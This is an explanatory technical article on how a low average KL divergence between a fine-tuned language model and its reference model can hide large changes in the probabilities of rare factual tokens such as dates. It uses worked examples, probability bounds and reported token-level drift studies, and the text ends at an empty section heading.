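# How a small average KL divergence can hide large changes on rare factual tokens

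## What KL divergence from a reference model measures

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Developers often use it to check how much a large language model has changed as they adapt it to a new purpose. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier version, the reference model, and compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text. Some developers add the divergence to the training objective as a penalty, some set a limit on it, and others only track it. A low average divergence suggests that the model still behaves much as it did. Whether it also shows that the model still knows particular names, dates and numbers depends on what goes into the average.

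### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prefix (the prompt plus any response text so far), the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a response, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on its prefix.

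Pretraining sets these probabilities by training the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and most of a model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning follows, on much less data. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides it into three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example responses. Lambert regards this stage as mostly teaching format and the basics of following instructions.
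- In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then writes its own responses and shifts probability towards those that score well.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check in place of the reward model, for instance whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution.

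The training stages use very different amounts of data. The research institute Ai2 trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million examples in SFT, about a million pairs of responses in preference training, and only about 10,000 prompts in RLVR.

KL divergence also depends on the choice of reference model. The natural choice for SFT is the pretrained model, while RLHF usually uses the SFT model. If RLHF also starts from the SFT model, the divergence starts at zero, so it doesn't include changes SFT had already made to the model's factual predictions.

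### From one token to a whole response

Take one prefix, and let $p(v)$ be the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to token $v$ and $q(v)$ the probability that the reference model gives to it. The per-token KL at that prefix is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by its probability under the first model named. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If there are three possible tokens and fine-tuning moves their probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the reference model to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the per-token KL is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.7) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.03 nats.

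KL divergence is not symmetric. The formula above, with the fine-tuned model first, is the reverse KL, and KL(*q* ‖ *p*), with the reference model first, is the forward KL. In the three-token example the two are nearly equal (0.029 and 0.027 nats), but they can differ widely when a token is likely under one model and has almost no probability under the other. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model puts 99.9% on one of them, the reverse KL is 0.69 nats and the forward KL is 2.76. As the fine-tuned model's probability for the other token approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.693. The names vary in the literature. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for KL(*q* ‖ *p*).

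The same definition applies to whole responses, with the sum running over every possible string of tokens. Nobody can compute that sum directly, but the chain rule of KL divergence breaks it into per-token pieces. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, set out the proof for language models. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a sum over its tokens:

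$$\log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it, and $T$ is the length. Now average both sides over responses that the fine-tuned model writes. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses. On the right, the term at position $t$ depends only on the prefix and on the token at $t$, so whatever comes later drops out. Holding the prefix fixed and averaging over the token at $t$ gives the per-token KL at that prefix. Adding up the positions gives

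$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The sequence KL is thus the expected sum of the per-token KLs over a response. The symbol $y \sim p$ means that the prefixes come from the model named first, so a reverse sequence KL covers text that the fine-tuned model writes, and a forward sequence KL covers text that the reference model writes. As Zucchet and Linderman point out, this link between the formula and the source of the text holds only for divergences between whole responses. A developer who works token by token can apply either formula to text from any source, so a reported KL is clear only if its author specifies both the formula and the text.

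Papers also report different averages under the same name. Some use the sequence KL, which is the sum over a response, while others divide that sum by the response's length to get an average per token. In one experiment in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) aimed for a sequence KL of 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens, which is a third of a nat per token. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, the same 8 nats would average 0.008 nats per token, which looks like a much smaller change. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), for example, plots drift per token.

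Either number is usually averaged over prompts too. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, say that researchers report the average over a corpus of prompts for tasks such as dialogue and summarisation. When responses vary in length, the result depends on the order of averaging. If one reply has 10 tokens and another has 990, each with 5 nats of divergence, dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.01 nats per token. Averaging within each reply first, and then across the two, gives about 0.25. The first method gives short factual answers very little weight, whereas the second counts every reply equally, so short answers can dominate the average.

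### The RLHF penalty and what developers expect from it

RLHF would drive the model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the reverse KL:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

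$D$ is the set of training prompts, $r$ is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) trained a sequence model for reward while holding it close to the original. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the reward is usually given once, at the end of the response, while the penalty is applied to each token. Training programs commonly estimate that penalty from the tokens the model samples.

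β is not a cap. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when the KL was above a target and lowering it when the KL was below. The coefficient still matters a good deal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, found that human ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Lambert writes of developers spending a "KL budget", a convenient name for any limit on average divergence, whether a hard cap, a penalty coefficient or a rule for when to stop.

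Ziegler and colleagues wanted the KL penalty to keep the model's output varied, to keep it within the range of text where the reward model was reliable and, in their style tasks, to keep it coherent and on topic. Preserving factual knowledge was not one of their original reasons. Later, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KL penalties as a widely used way to preserve abilities from pretraining, and *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) links distance from the reference model to the gradual erosion of those abilities. Some RLVR methods drop the penalty to let the model explore more freely, and use KL at most for monitoring.

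The expectation is reasonable on its face. A model's next-token probabilities carry its facts as well as its fluency, and if two models agreed on every prefix, they would answer every question with the same probabilities. The objective also gives some theoretical support. Lambert derives its exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to

$$q(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

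If two responses are identical except that one has the right date and the other a wrong date, and the reward model scores them equally, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. But with β at 0.02, a reward 0.1 higher for the wrong date multiplies its relative probability by about 148. Both results assume a perfect optimum on the prompts in $D$, which real training only approximates.

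In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in experiments that the KL divergence between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measured on the new task, predicted how much performance the model lost on earlier tasks. Lambert, who gives the measure as the forward KL, reports an R² of 0.96, meaning that the divergence accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting. This is strong evidence about overall performance on other tasks, but it doesn't show what happens to individual facts when the overall score barely changes.

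### Factual tokens and three meanings of "rare"

A factual token is a token whose choice decides whether a stated fact is right. Suppose a user asks when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the model answers, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." Nearly all of that sentence repeats the question, and the year determines whether it is true. The main competing answer is probably 1903, the year of her physics prize. The factual token is often the first token of a name, date or number. But if the model writes numbers one digit at a time, the factual token here is the third digit, because 1903 and 1911 both start with 19.

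The KL formula doesn't distinguish factual tokens from other tokens. If fine-tuning moves 20% of the probability from "won" to "received", the answer stays correct. An equal shift from "1911" to "1903", starting from the same probabilities, gives the same per-token KL but makes the model wrong more often. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* also objects that a KL penalty on the full distribution holds the model to the reference model's incorrect responses as well as its correct ones.

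Discussions of "rare facts" conflate three properties. A long-tail fact appears rarely in the pretraining data. A rarely asked fact is needed for few of the prompts used to measure KL. An unlikely token has low probability under the reference model in a given context. The date of Curie's chemistry prize is not a long-tail fact, since a great many documents give it, and a good model will assign 1911 a high probability after the words above. But it is a rarely asked fact in a run whose prompts are all mathematics problems. The founding year of a village football club is a long-tail fact, but if the prompts come from users of a local history service, they may ask for it every day. Its token may be unlikely, or the model may have memorised the one page that mentions it and assign it a probability close to 1. Many unlikely tokens, such as "obtained" in place of "won", have nothing to do with facts.

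The three properties also affect the average in different ways. How often the pretraining data states a fact matters only through its effect on the two models' probabilities. How often the prompts call for a fact determines how many of the averaged prefixes involve it. A token's probability determines its weight within a single prefix, which is why Zucchet and Linderman caution that a small average KL is a much weaker condition than a small change in the log-probability of every token. If a token starts out unlikely, its probability can change by a large factor and barely affect the average. This problem often affects long-tail facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe in their survey, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that the correct token for such a fact often lies in the low-probability region that common sampling methods cut off.

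Badhe and colleagues find no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge. Researchers commonly measure rarity by how often a token, a named entity or a document on the subject occurs in the training data. For a single fact, they can estimate rarity by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, or use a public measure of popularity such as Wikipedia page views if the training data is secret. To test whether a model knows the fact, they can ask for it in several phrasings and count the correct answers, or measure the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The second method also gives the margin, which is the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the strongest wrong one. A model that picks its top-scoring token can always get two facts right even if their margins are very different, but a small shift in scores can make it get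 the fact with the small margin wrong.

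## How much a changed fact adds to the average

A model can lose a fact at a single token, while an average KL covers hundreds of tokens per response and often thousands of prompts. Simple arithmetic shows how much such a loss adds to the average, and therefore what changes a low average can hide. Finding out where the divergence falls in real fine-tuned models requires measuring it.

### One changed date

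Suppose a user asks for the history of a village football club, and the reply includes the year the club was founded. Just before the year, the reference model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the first token of the correct date, and the fine-tuned model assigns it 0.05. The other tokens keep the same relative probabilities, so each becomes 9.5 times as likely.

Call the right token $a$. The per-token KL at this prefix splits into two parts:

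$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \left[\,p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)} + (1-p(a))\log\frac{1-p(a)}{1-q(a)}\,\right] + (1-p(a))\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{rest}} \,\|\, q_{\text{rest}})$$

The bracket treats the choice as having only two outcomes, the right token or anything else. The last term compares how the two models divide probability among the other tokens, after rescaling each model's shares to add up to one. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* derives the same split for the forward KL, with correct and incorrect responses in place of tokens. Here the other tokens keep their proportions, so the last term is zero and the bracket gives the whole divergence:

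- Reverse KL: 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.10) = −0.145 + 2.139, or 1.99 nats.
- Forward KL: 0.90 × log(0.90/0.05) + 0.10 × log(0.10/0.95) = 2.601 − 0.225, or 2.38 nats.

These are the smallest values possible for a fall from 0.90 to 0.05, because the last term is never negative. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which describes a training method that monitors the two-outcome value instead of the full divergence, also notes that this value is a lower bound. The divergence is larger when the lost probability goes to one particular error. If a wrong year had a probability of 0.02 in the reference model and takes all of the lost 0.85, the reverse KL is 3.14 nats and the forward KL is 2.53.

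If the date appears in a reply of 500 tokens and the two models agree everywhere else, the 1.99 nats become 0.004 nats per token. If one prompt in 1,000 asks about the club and nothing changes on the other 999, the average over prompts rises by 0.002 nats per response, even though the model now gives the right date one time in twenty instead of nine times in ten.

A wrong date that spans several tokens need not add more to the average than one that takes a single token. After the model generates a wrong first token, the reverse KL compares the two models' predictions given that token, and both may predict the same ending for the wrong date. Repeating the year later in the reply need not add more either, since both models may copy it from the earlier text.

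The average KL divergence rises slowly as more facts change. If 1% of prompts each require a different date, and all of those dates change in this way, the average rises by 0.02 nats per response, or 0.00004 nats per token. If every prompt requires a date and every date changes, the average is still only 0.004 nats per token.

In practice, nobody would notice the single change. Ziegler and colleagues saw differences between identical runs, and averaging over a sample of responses adds sampling error. If the KL of individual responses has a standard deviation of 10 nats, an average over 10,000 responses has a standard error of 0.1 nats, which is 50 times the 0.002-nat rise from the changed date. A developer would need 25 million responses to bring the standard error down to the size of that rise. Estimating each response's KL from the tokens the model sampled adds more noise, enough that the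 simplest estimate can come out negative, as Amini and colleagues point out.

### Short answers

If the user asks only for the year and the model replies in five tokens, the same 1.99 nats average 0.40 nats per token, which is a very large divergence when measured on that reply alone. The table also gives the averages over all 1,000 replies, assuming that the other 999 have 500 tokens each and no divergence.

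| Average | Date in a 500-token reply | Date in a 5-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| Per token, within the reply | 0.004 | 0.40 |
| Per response, over 1,000 prompts | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total nats divided by total tokens, over 1,000 prompts | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| Per token within each reply, then over 1,000 prompts | 0.000004 | 0.0004 |

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* estimates KL as in the last row. Even there, 0.0004 nats is far too little to stand out, because developers would normally report the average to two decimal places. A changed fact is obvious in short answers only if the developer reports those answers separately or if they make up much of the prompt set. On a set of 1,000 questions with five-token answers, 100 changed dates would bring the average to 0.04 nats per token.

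### Dilution in a penalty

The average works a little differently as a training penalty than as a measurement. With β at 0.02, the top of the range that worked best for InstructGPT, a changed date lowers the reward for the response that contains it by about 0.04 units. The prompt's rarity doesn't affect this trade-off, because its frequency multiplies both the reward and the penalty. If training could adjust each prompt separately, the penalty would protect a rarely asked fact as much as a common one.

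A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training can't make such separate adjustments. Averaged over prompts, restoring the date improves the objective by only 0.00004. An update that damages the date as a side effect therefore still improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that. Training might find another update that brings the same reward without the damage, but the penalty favors that update only very slightly.

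### What a low average does guarantee

Per-token KL is never negative, so large values at some positions can't cancel against negative ones elsewhere. This gives a simple limit on how common large changes can be. Let $m$ be the average per-token KL, and let $s$ be the share of positions where it is at least $t$. Those positions alone contribute at least $s \times t$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so

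$$s \le \frac{m}{t}$$

By Markov's inequality, if the average is 0.01 nats per token, at most 0.5% of positions can have a divergence of 1.99 nats or more, which is two positions in a 500-token reply. The inequality limits the number of such changes but not their location. Two positions are enough to change both the year the club was founded and the name of its founder.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. If $D$ is the average sequence KL over prompts and one prompt makes up a fraction $f$ of them, that prompt contributes $f$ times its own sequence KL, so

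$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompt}} \le \frac{D}{f}$$

This limit is useful for a prompt that makes up half the set, but too loose to help with a rare one. At 0.1 nats per token and 500 tokens per reply, $D$ is 50 nats, and a prompt with a frequency of one in 1,000 could have a sequence KL of 50,000 nats. The limit would rule out the changed date only if the average were below 0.002 nats per response, or 0.000004 nats per token.

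A low average does give real guarantees about other averages. The usual tool is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. No token's probability, and no group of tokens' combined probability, can change by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality then connects it to KL:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

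Where the per-token KL is 0.02 nats, no token's probability can have changed by more than 0.10. For the changed date, the reverse KL gives a limit of 1.00, and the actual fall is 0.85. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) extends the inequality to averages. The average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never greater than the square root of the numbers' average, so the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL.

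The inequality also applies to whole responses. Over the prompts in the average, the share of sampled replies that are correct can't change by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$. If $D$ is 0.02 nats per response, accuracy on those prompts can fall by at most 10 percentage points. If replies have five tokens and the average is 0.02 nats per token, $D$ is 0.1 and accuracy can fall by at most 22 points. With 500-token replies at the same average per token, $D$ is 10 nats and the bound is above 1, so it no longer limits the loss of accuracy. A small KL can rule out a large loss of accuracy across a set of short factual questions if the average is taken over those questions, but it can't rule out the complete loss of a few answers within the set.

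### Reported levels of drift

Real runs have divergences well above the level at which these guarantees help. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 ways, varying the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the dataset (general instructions or school mathematics), and whether training changed all the weights or only small added matrices. Most of the resulting models diverged from the starting model by between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token. Beyond about 0.3, helpfulness scores collapsed. In the earlier safety training, the researchers had tuned β to keep the per-token KL near 0.1.

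A 500-token reply that averages 0.3 nats per token has a total of 150 nats, enough for 75 changes as large as the one in the example. An average of 0.1 allows 25 such changes, and 0.02, the low end of the range, allows five. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations allowed four.

Much of a fine-tuned model's divergence may come from changes in wording and format, but a small part of a normal value would be enough to account for one wrong date in every reply. If that were the only change, the average would be 0.004 nats per token, a fifth of the lowest value in the reported range. A developer who saw that number would probably conclude that the model had barely changed.

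The researchers found the threshold of 0.3 by scoring replies with a reward model for helpfulness, so it marks the point at which replies become generally bad. A reply can be fluent, relevant and helpful in tone but still give the wrong year. In the theory section of the same paper, they deliberately apply the KL limit to the average over prompts rather than to each prompt, so that a model can change a great deal on the prompts of its new task. This also allows large changes on any other prompt with a small enough share of the average.

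### The effect of direction

Reverse KL and forward KL were fairly close in the example of the date. They diverge when fine-tuning removes a token altogether. If the fine-tuned model gives the right token a probability of zero, that token's term in the reverse KL is zero by convention. Every other token becomes more likely by the same factor, $1/(1-q(a))$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = -\log(1 - q(a))$$

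Removing a token with a reference probability of 0.9 produces a reverse KL of 2.30 nats, while removing one with a probability of 0.02 produces only 0.02 nats. The forward KL is infinite in both cases.

Thus, completely erasing a well-known answer adds little more to the reverse KL than reducing its probability from 0.90 to 0.05. Erasing an unlikely answer adds far less. This matters for long-tail facts if the model assigns the right answer a low probability, and how often models do so is an empirical question.

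Forward KL becomes infinite if the right token's probability falls to zero, which can give a false sense of safety because language models normally compute probabilities with a function that never returns exactly zero. The relevant case is a very large fall. If the right token goes from 0.02 to 0.0001, the reverse KL is 0.020 nats and the forward KL is 0.086. Each further tenfold drop adds about 0.046 nats (0.02 × log 10) to the forward KL. Even at a probability of one in a billion, the forward KL would be below 0.33 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token when averaged over 500 tokens. Switching to forward KL increases the penalty for erasing a fact, mostly when the reference model was confident about it.

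When an error gains probability, the order reverses and reverse KL is larger than forward KL. If a wrong date rises from 0.02 to 0.50 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the reverse KL is 1.27 nats and the forward KL is 0.60 nats. A reverse KL penalty is therefore larger for a new, confident error than for the loss of an answer that was already unlikely.

### Changing the top answer

Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, losing a fact adds the least KL when the right token was only slightly more likely than the next one. Suppose only two dates are plausible, and the probability of the right one falls from 0.51 to 0.49 while the other rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The KL in either direction is 0.02 × log(0.51/0.49), or 0.0008 nats. Greedy decoding then switches from always giving the right date to always giving the wrong one. About 2,500 such switches add as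 much KL as the fall from 0.90 to 0.05.

If the program samples in proportion to the probabilities, the same change barely matters, since the model gives the right date 49% of the time, down from 51%. KL compares probabilities, so it is also small here. An accuracy test with greedy decoding is much more sensitive near a tie and can exaggerate how much knowledge a model has lost.

The margin determines how much divergence a switch requires. Let $b$ be the strongest wrong token. The cheapest way to bring $a$ and $b$ level, measured in reverse KL, is to move both in proportion to $\sqrt{q(a)\,q(b)}$ and leave the other tokens in their old proportions. The cost is

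$$-\log\left[1 - \left(\sqrt{q(a)} - \sqrt{q(b)}\right)^2\right]$$

With only two candidates, the costs in reverse KL are as follows.

| Reference probability of the right token | Nats to bring the wrong token level | Nats to remove the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.0002 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 4.61 |

In the football club example, if the strongest wrong year has a reference probability of 0.02, it can tie with the correct year only if the reverse KL at that token is at least 1.05 nats. The formula therefore guarantees that the greedy answer is still right if the reverse KL at that exact prefix is below 1.05 nats. To use this guarantee, a developer needs the KL at the date itself rather than an average over the reply or over the prompts.

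### The mean and the maximum

Before RLHF became common, reinforcement learning researchers had already faced the problem that a small average change can hide a large local one. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) trained controllers for simulated robots and Atari games through a series of limited updates. A controller, or policy, gives each possible action a probability in each state, much as a language model gives each token a probability after each prefix. They proved that the new policy's expected reward is at least an estimate based on the old policy's behaviour, minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state.

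The constant is $4\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards and $\epsilon$ is the largest gain or loss from a single action compared with the policy's usual behaviour. At a discount of 0.99, the constant is 39,600 times $\epsilon$, and a penalty this large would keep each update extremely small. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit. They also found it impractical to limit the KL at every state, because this creates too many constraints. Their working algorithm instead limits the average KL over visited states, which they call a "heuristic approximation".

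"Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports some evidence that limiting the average KL divergence across states is a good substitute for limiting the maximum. On a standard problem in which the controller balances a pole on a cart, a version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly and gave broadly similar results. This was the only problem on which that version could be run, and the policy had just six parameters. Such a small policy can hardly change a lot in one unusual state and stay the same everywhere else. A network with billions of parameters has much more freedom to do this, so the cart result gives little reassurance about rare facts.

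*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a firmer basis for using the average by proving that a limit on an update's mean KL also bounds how much performance the update can lose in the worst case. Performance here means expected reward over everything the policy does, and a rare state has as little weight in that as in the mean KL. The bound is useful for a controller that needs to walk, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer stays correct.

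Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no function of the sequence KL can bound a language model's largest per-token KL. Their proof uses a single rare context where the per-token KL is 1 nat, with zero KL everywhere else. As the probability of that context shrinks, the sequence KL approaches zero but the maximum per-token KL stays at 1 nat. The football club example has the same structure, with a divergence of 1.99 nats and a context probability of one in 1,000.

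A limit on the maximum per-token KL over all possible prefixes would protect rare facts. If that maximum were 0.0001 nats, Pinsker's inequality would keep every token's probability within about 0.007 of its old value, however rare the prefix. The same limit guarantees little about total reward in long responses. Li and colleagues calculate that, with 4,096 tokens, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 in the predicted reward, even though the reward can't exceed 1. Their own best bound from KL alone is 8.2.

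Checking every possible prefix is out of the question, so methods for language models check the responses they have. Three recent ones do this differently:

- Trust region masking, the method of Li and colleagues, discards a whole response from the update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. A change of 1.99 nats would stand out at once, whatever the length of the reply.
- *FlashREINFORCE* discards a response if its average two-outcome KL is too high. Its argument against the maximum is that one token sets it, so the maximum tends to rise with the length of the response, whereas an average has the same scale at every length. The price is that the changed date goes back to counting for 0.004 nats in a reply of 500 tokens.
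- The method in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a weighted average over every initial stretch of the response, mainly because an early change affects everything the model writes afterwards. With equal weights, the changed date would bring this average to 0.2 nats if it came at the tenth token and to 0.004 if it came at the five-hundredth.

All three methods compare the model in training with the version that generated the response, which is usually only slightly older. They limit the size of each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large distance from the frozen reference model. Even the masking method takes its maximum over the tokens of sampled responses, so that maximum doesn't include a date that no training prompt asks for.

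## Which tokens change in fine-tuned models

An average KL divergence of 0.02 nats per token could come from slight changes at every position or from large changes at a few. The average also doesn't show whether the changed tokens are greetings, steps in a calculation or dates. Several research groups have compared a fine-tuned model with its starting model one position at a time and found that most positions barely change, and that most of the tokens that do change have little to do with stored facts.

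### Sparse changes under RLVR

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied Alibaba's pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B and two RLVR versions of it, SimpleRL and DAPO. Both versions were trained with variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. SimpleRL constrains training fairly tightly, while DAPO has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update.

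Each RLVR model answered the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) 32 times. At every position in the responses, the researchers gave the RLVR model and the base model (the pretrained starting point) the same prefix and compared their next-token distributions. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two:

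$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

JS divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the results. In the football club example, where the probability of the right date falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the JS divergence is 0.43 nats.

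More than 83% of positions had a divergence near zero under DAPO, and more than 98% under SimpleRL. Meng and colleagues found similar sparsity on the 2025 AIME, on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, and in other Qwen and Mistral models. Since DAPO has no KL penalty, the sparsity doesn't depend on one.

On average, divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The researchers link the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. In individual responses, large divergences were scattered throughout.

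The changes also became more concentrated as training went on. In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence grew faster than the lower percentiles. The researchers trained this model with two different limits, 28% and 20%, on how far an update could usefully raise a token's probability. The 20% limit left more positions unchanged than the 28% limit did, but the positions that changed most had larger divergences.

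A fine-tuned model can lose facts even if only 2% of the tokens in a reply change. In a 500-token reply, that is ten tokens, and a founding year may take up only one.

### Broader changes under supervised fine-tuning

SFT changed far more of the text. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on 42,000 example responses and repeated the AIME comparison. They found more positions with high divergence, larger values at those positions, and elevated divergence across the whole response. SFT also more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model. This fits with SFT training the model to reproduce text it might never have generated.

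Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler method, based on ranks, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* to compare base models with their chat versions. The fine-tuned model generates a reply with greedy decoding, and the researchers look up where each token ranks in the base model's predictions for the same prefix. A position is "unshifted" if the token also ranks first in the base model, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied this method to models they had trained on synthetic reasoning problems.

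| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base and chat model, Lin and colleagues | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after SFT, Zhang and colleagues | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after GRPO, Zhang and colleagues | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The figures in the first row are averages over 1,000 prompts. Lin and colleagues reported a slightly lower share of shifted tokens, 5% to 7%, across three pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The chat model had gone through RLHF in one pair and through SFT alone in the other two.

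The gap between SFT and GRPO partly reflects how much training each involved. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for SFT than for GRPO, and trained on about 114,000 examples for SFT but about 10,000 prompts for GRPO. Their results don't isolate the effect of the training method. Even so, both research groups, using different models, data and measures, found that reinforcement learning changed the model much less than SFT did.

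In one GRPO run, Zhang and colleagues recorded a smoothed KL from the reference model that stayed below 0.004, while the mean reward (the share of correct answers) rose from 0.61 to 0.81. This KL is almost certainly an average per token, because if 0.004 nats were the KL of whole responses, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in mean reward to 4.5 percentage points. Responses had grown to about 1,330 tokens by the end of the run, so 0.004 nats per token would add up to about 5 nats per response, enough for two changes as large as the fall in the date's probability from 0.90 to 0.05.

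### Swapping the changed tokens

Meng and colleagues tested whether the few changed positions matter by swapping tokens between the two models during generation. The base model wrote the response, but the RLVR model supplied the next token wherever the JS divergence exceeded a threshold. The base model then continued from the altered text. They also ran the reverse, with the RLVR model writing the response and the base model supplying the tokens at high-divergence positions. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1.

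The table shows how many tokens per response the researchers had to replace to roughly match the other model's accuracy. It excludes replacements that were identical to the original token.

| Model and exam | RLVR tokens added to base responses | Change in accuracy | Base tokens added to RLVR responses | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% to over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% to under 8.3% |
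| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% to over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% to under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% to over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% to under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% to over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% to under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of replacements rose, so the gain came from many small decisions. Most of the base model's replacement tokens looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. They still led to different solutions because all the later text depended on them.

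These experiments show that a small share of positions can account for nearly all of a large change in performance. A developer could tell little about the size of that change from the share of unchanged tokens or the average divergence alone. Factual errors differ from the changes in these experiments in two ways, however. A wrong founding year may affect only one sentence, whereas an early choice of method can redirect a whole solution. Training also rewarded changes that improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but it offered no comparable reward for replacing a correct date with a wrong one. The experiments are therefore evidence that fine-tuning concentrates its effects, but they don't show that it makes models less accurate about facts.

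### Style, reasoning and knowledge

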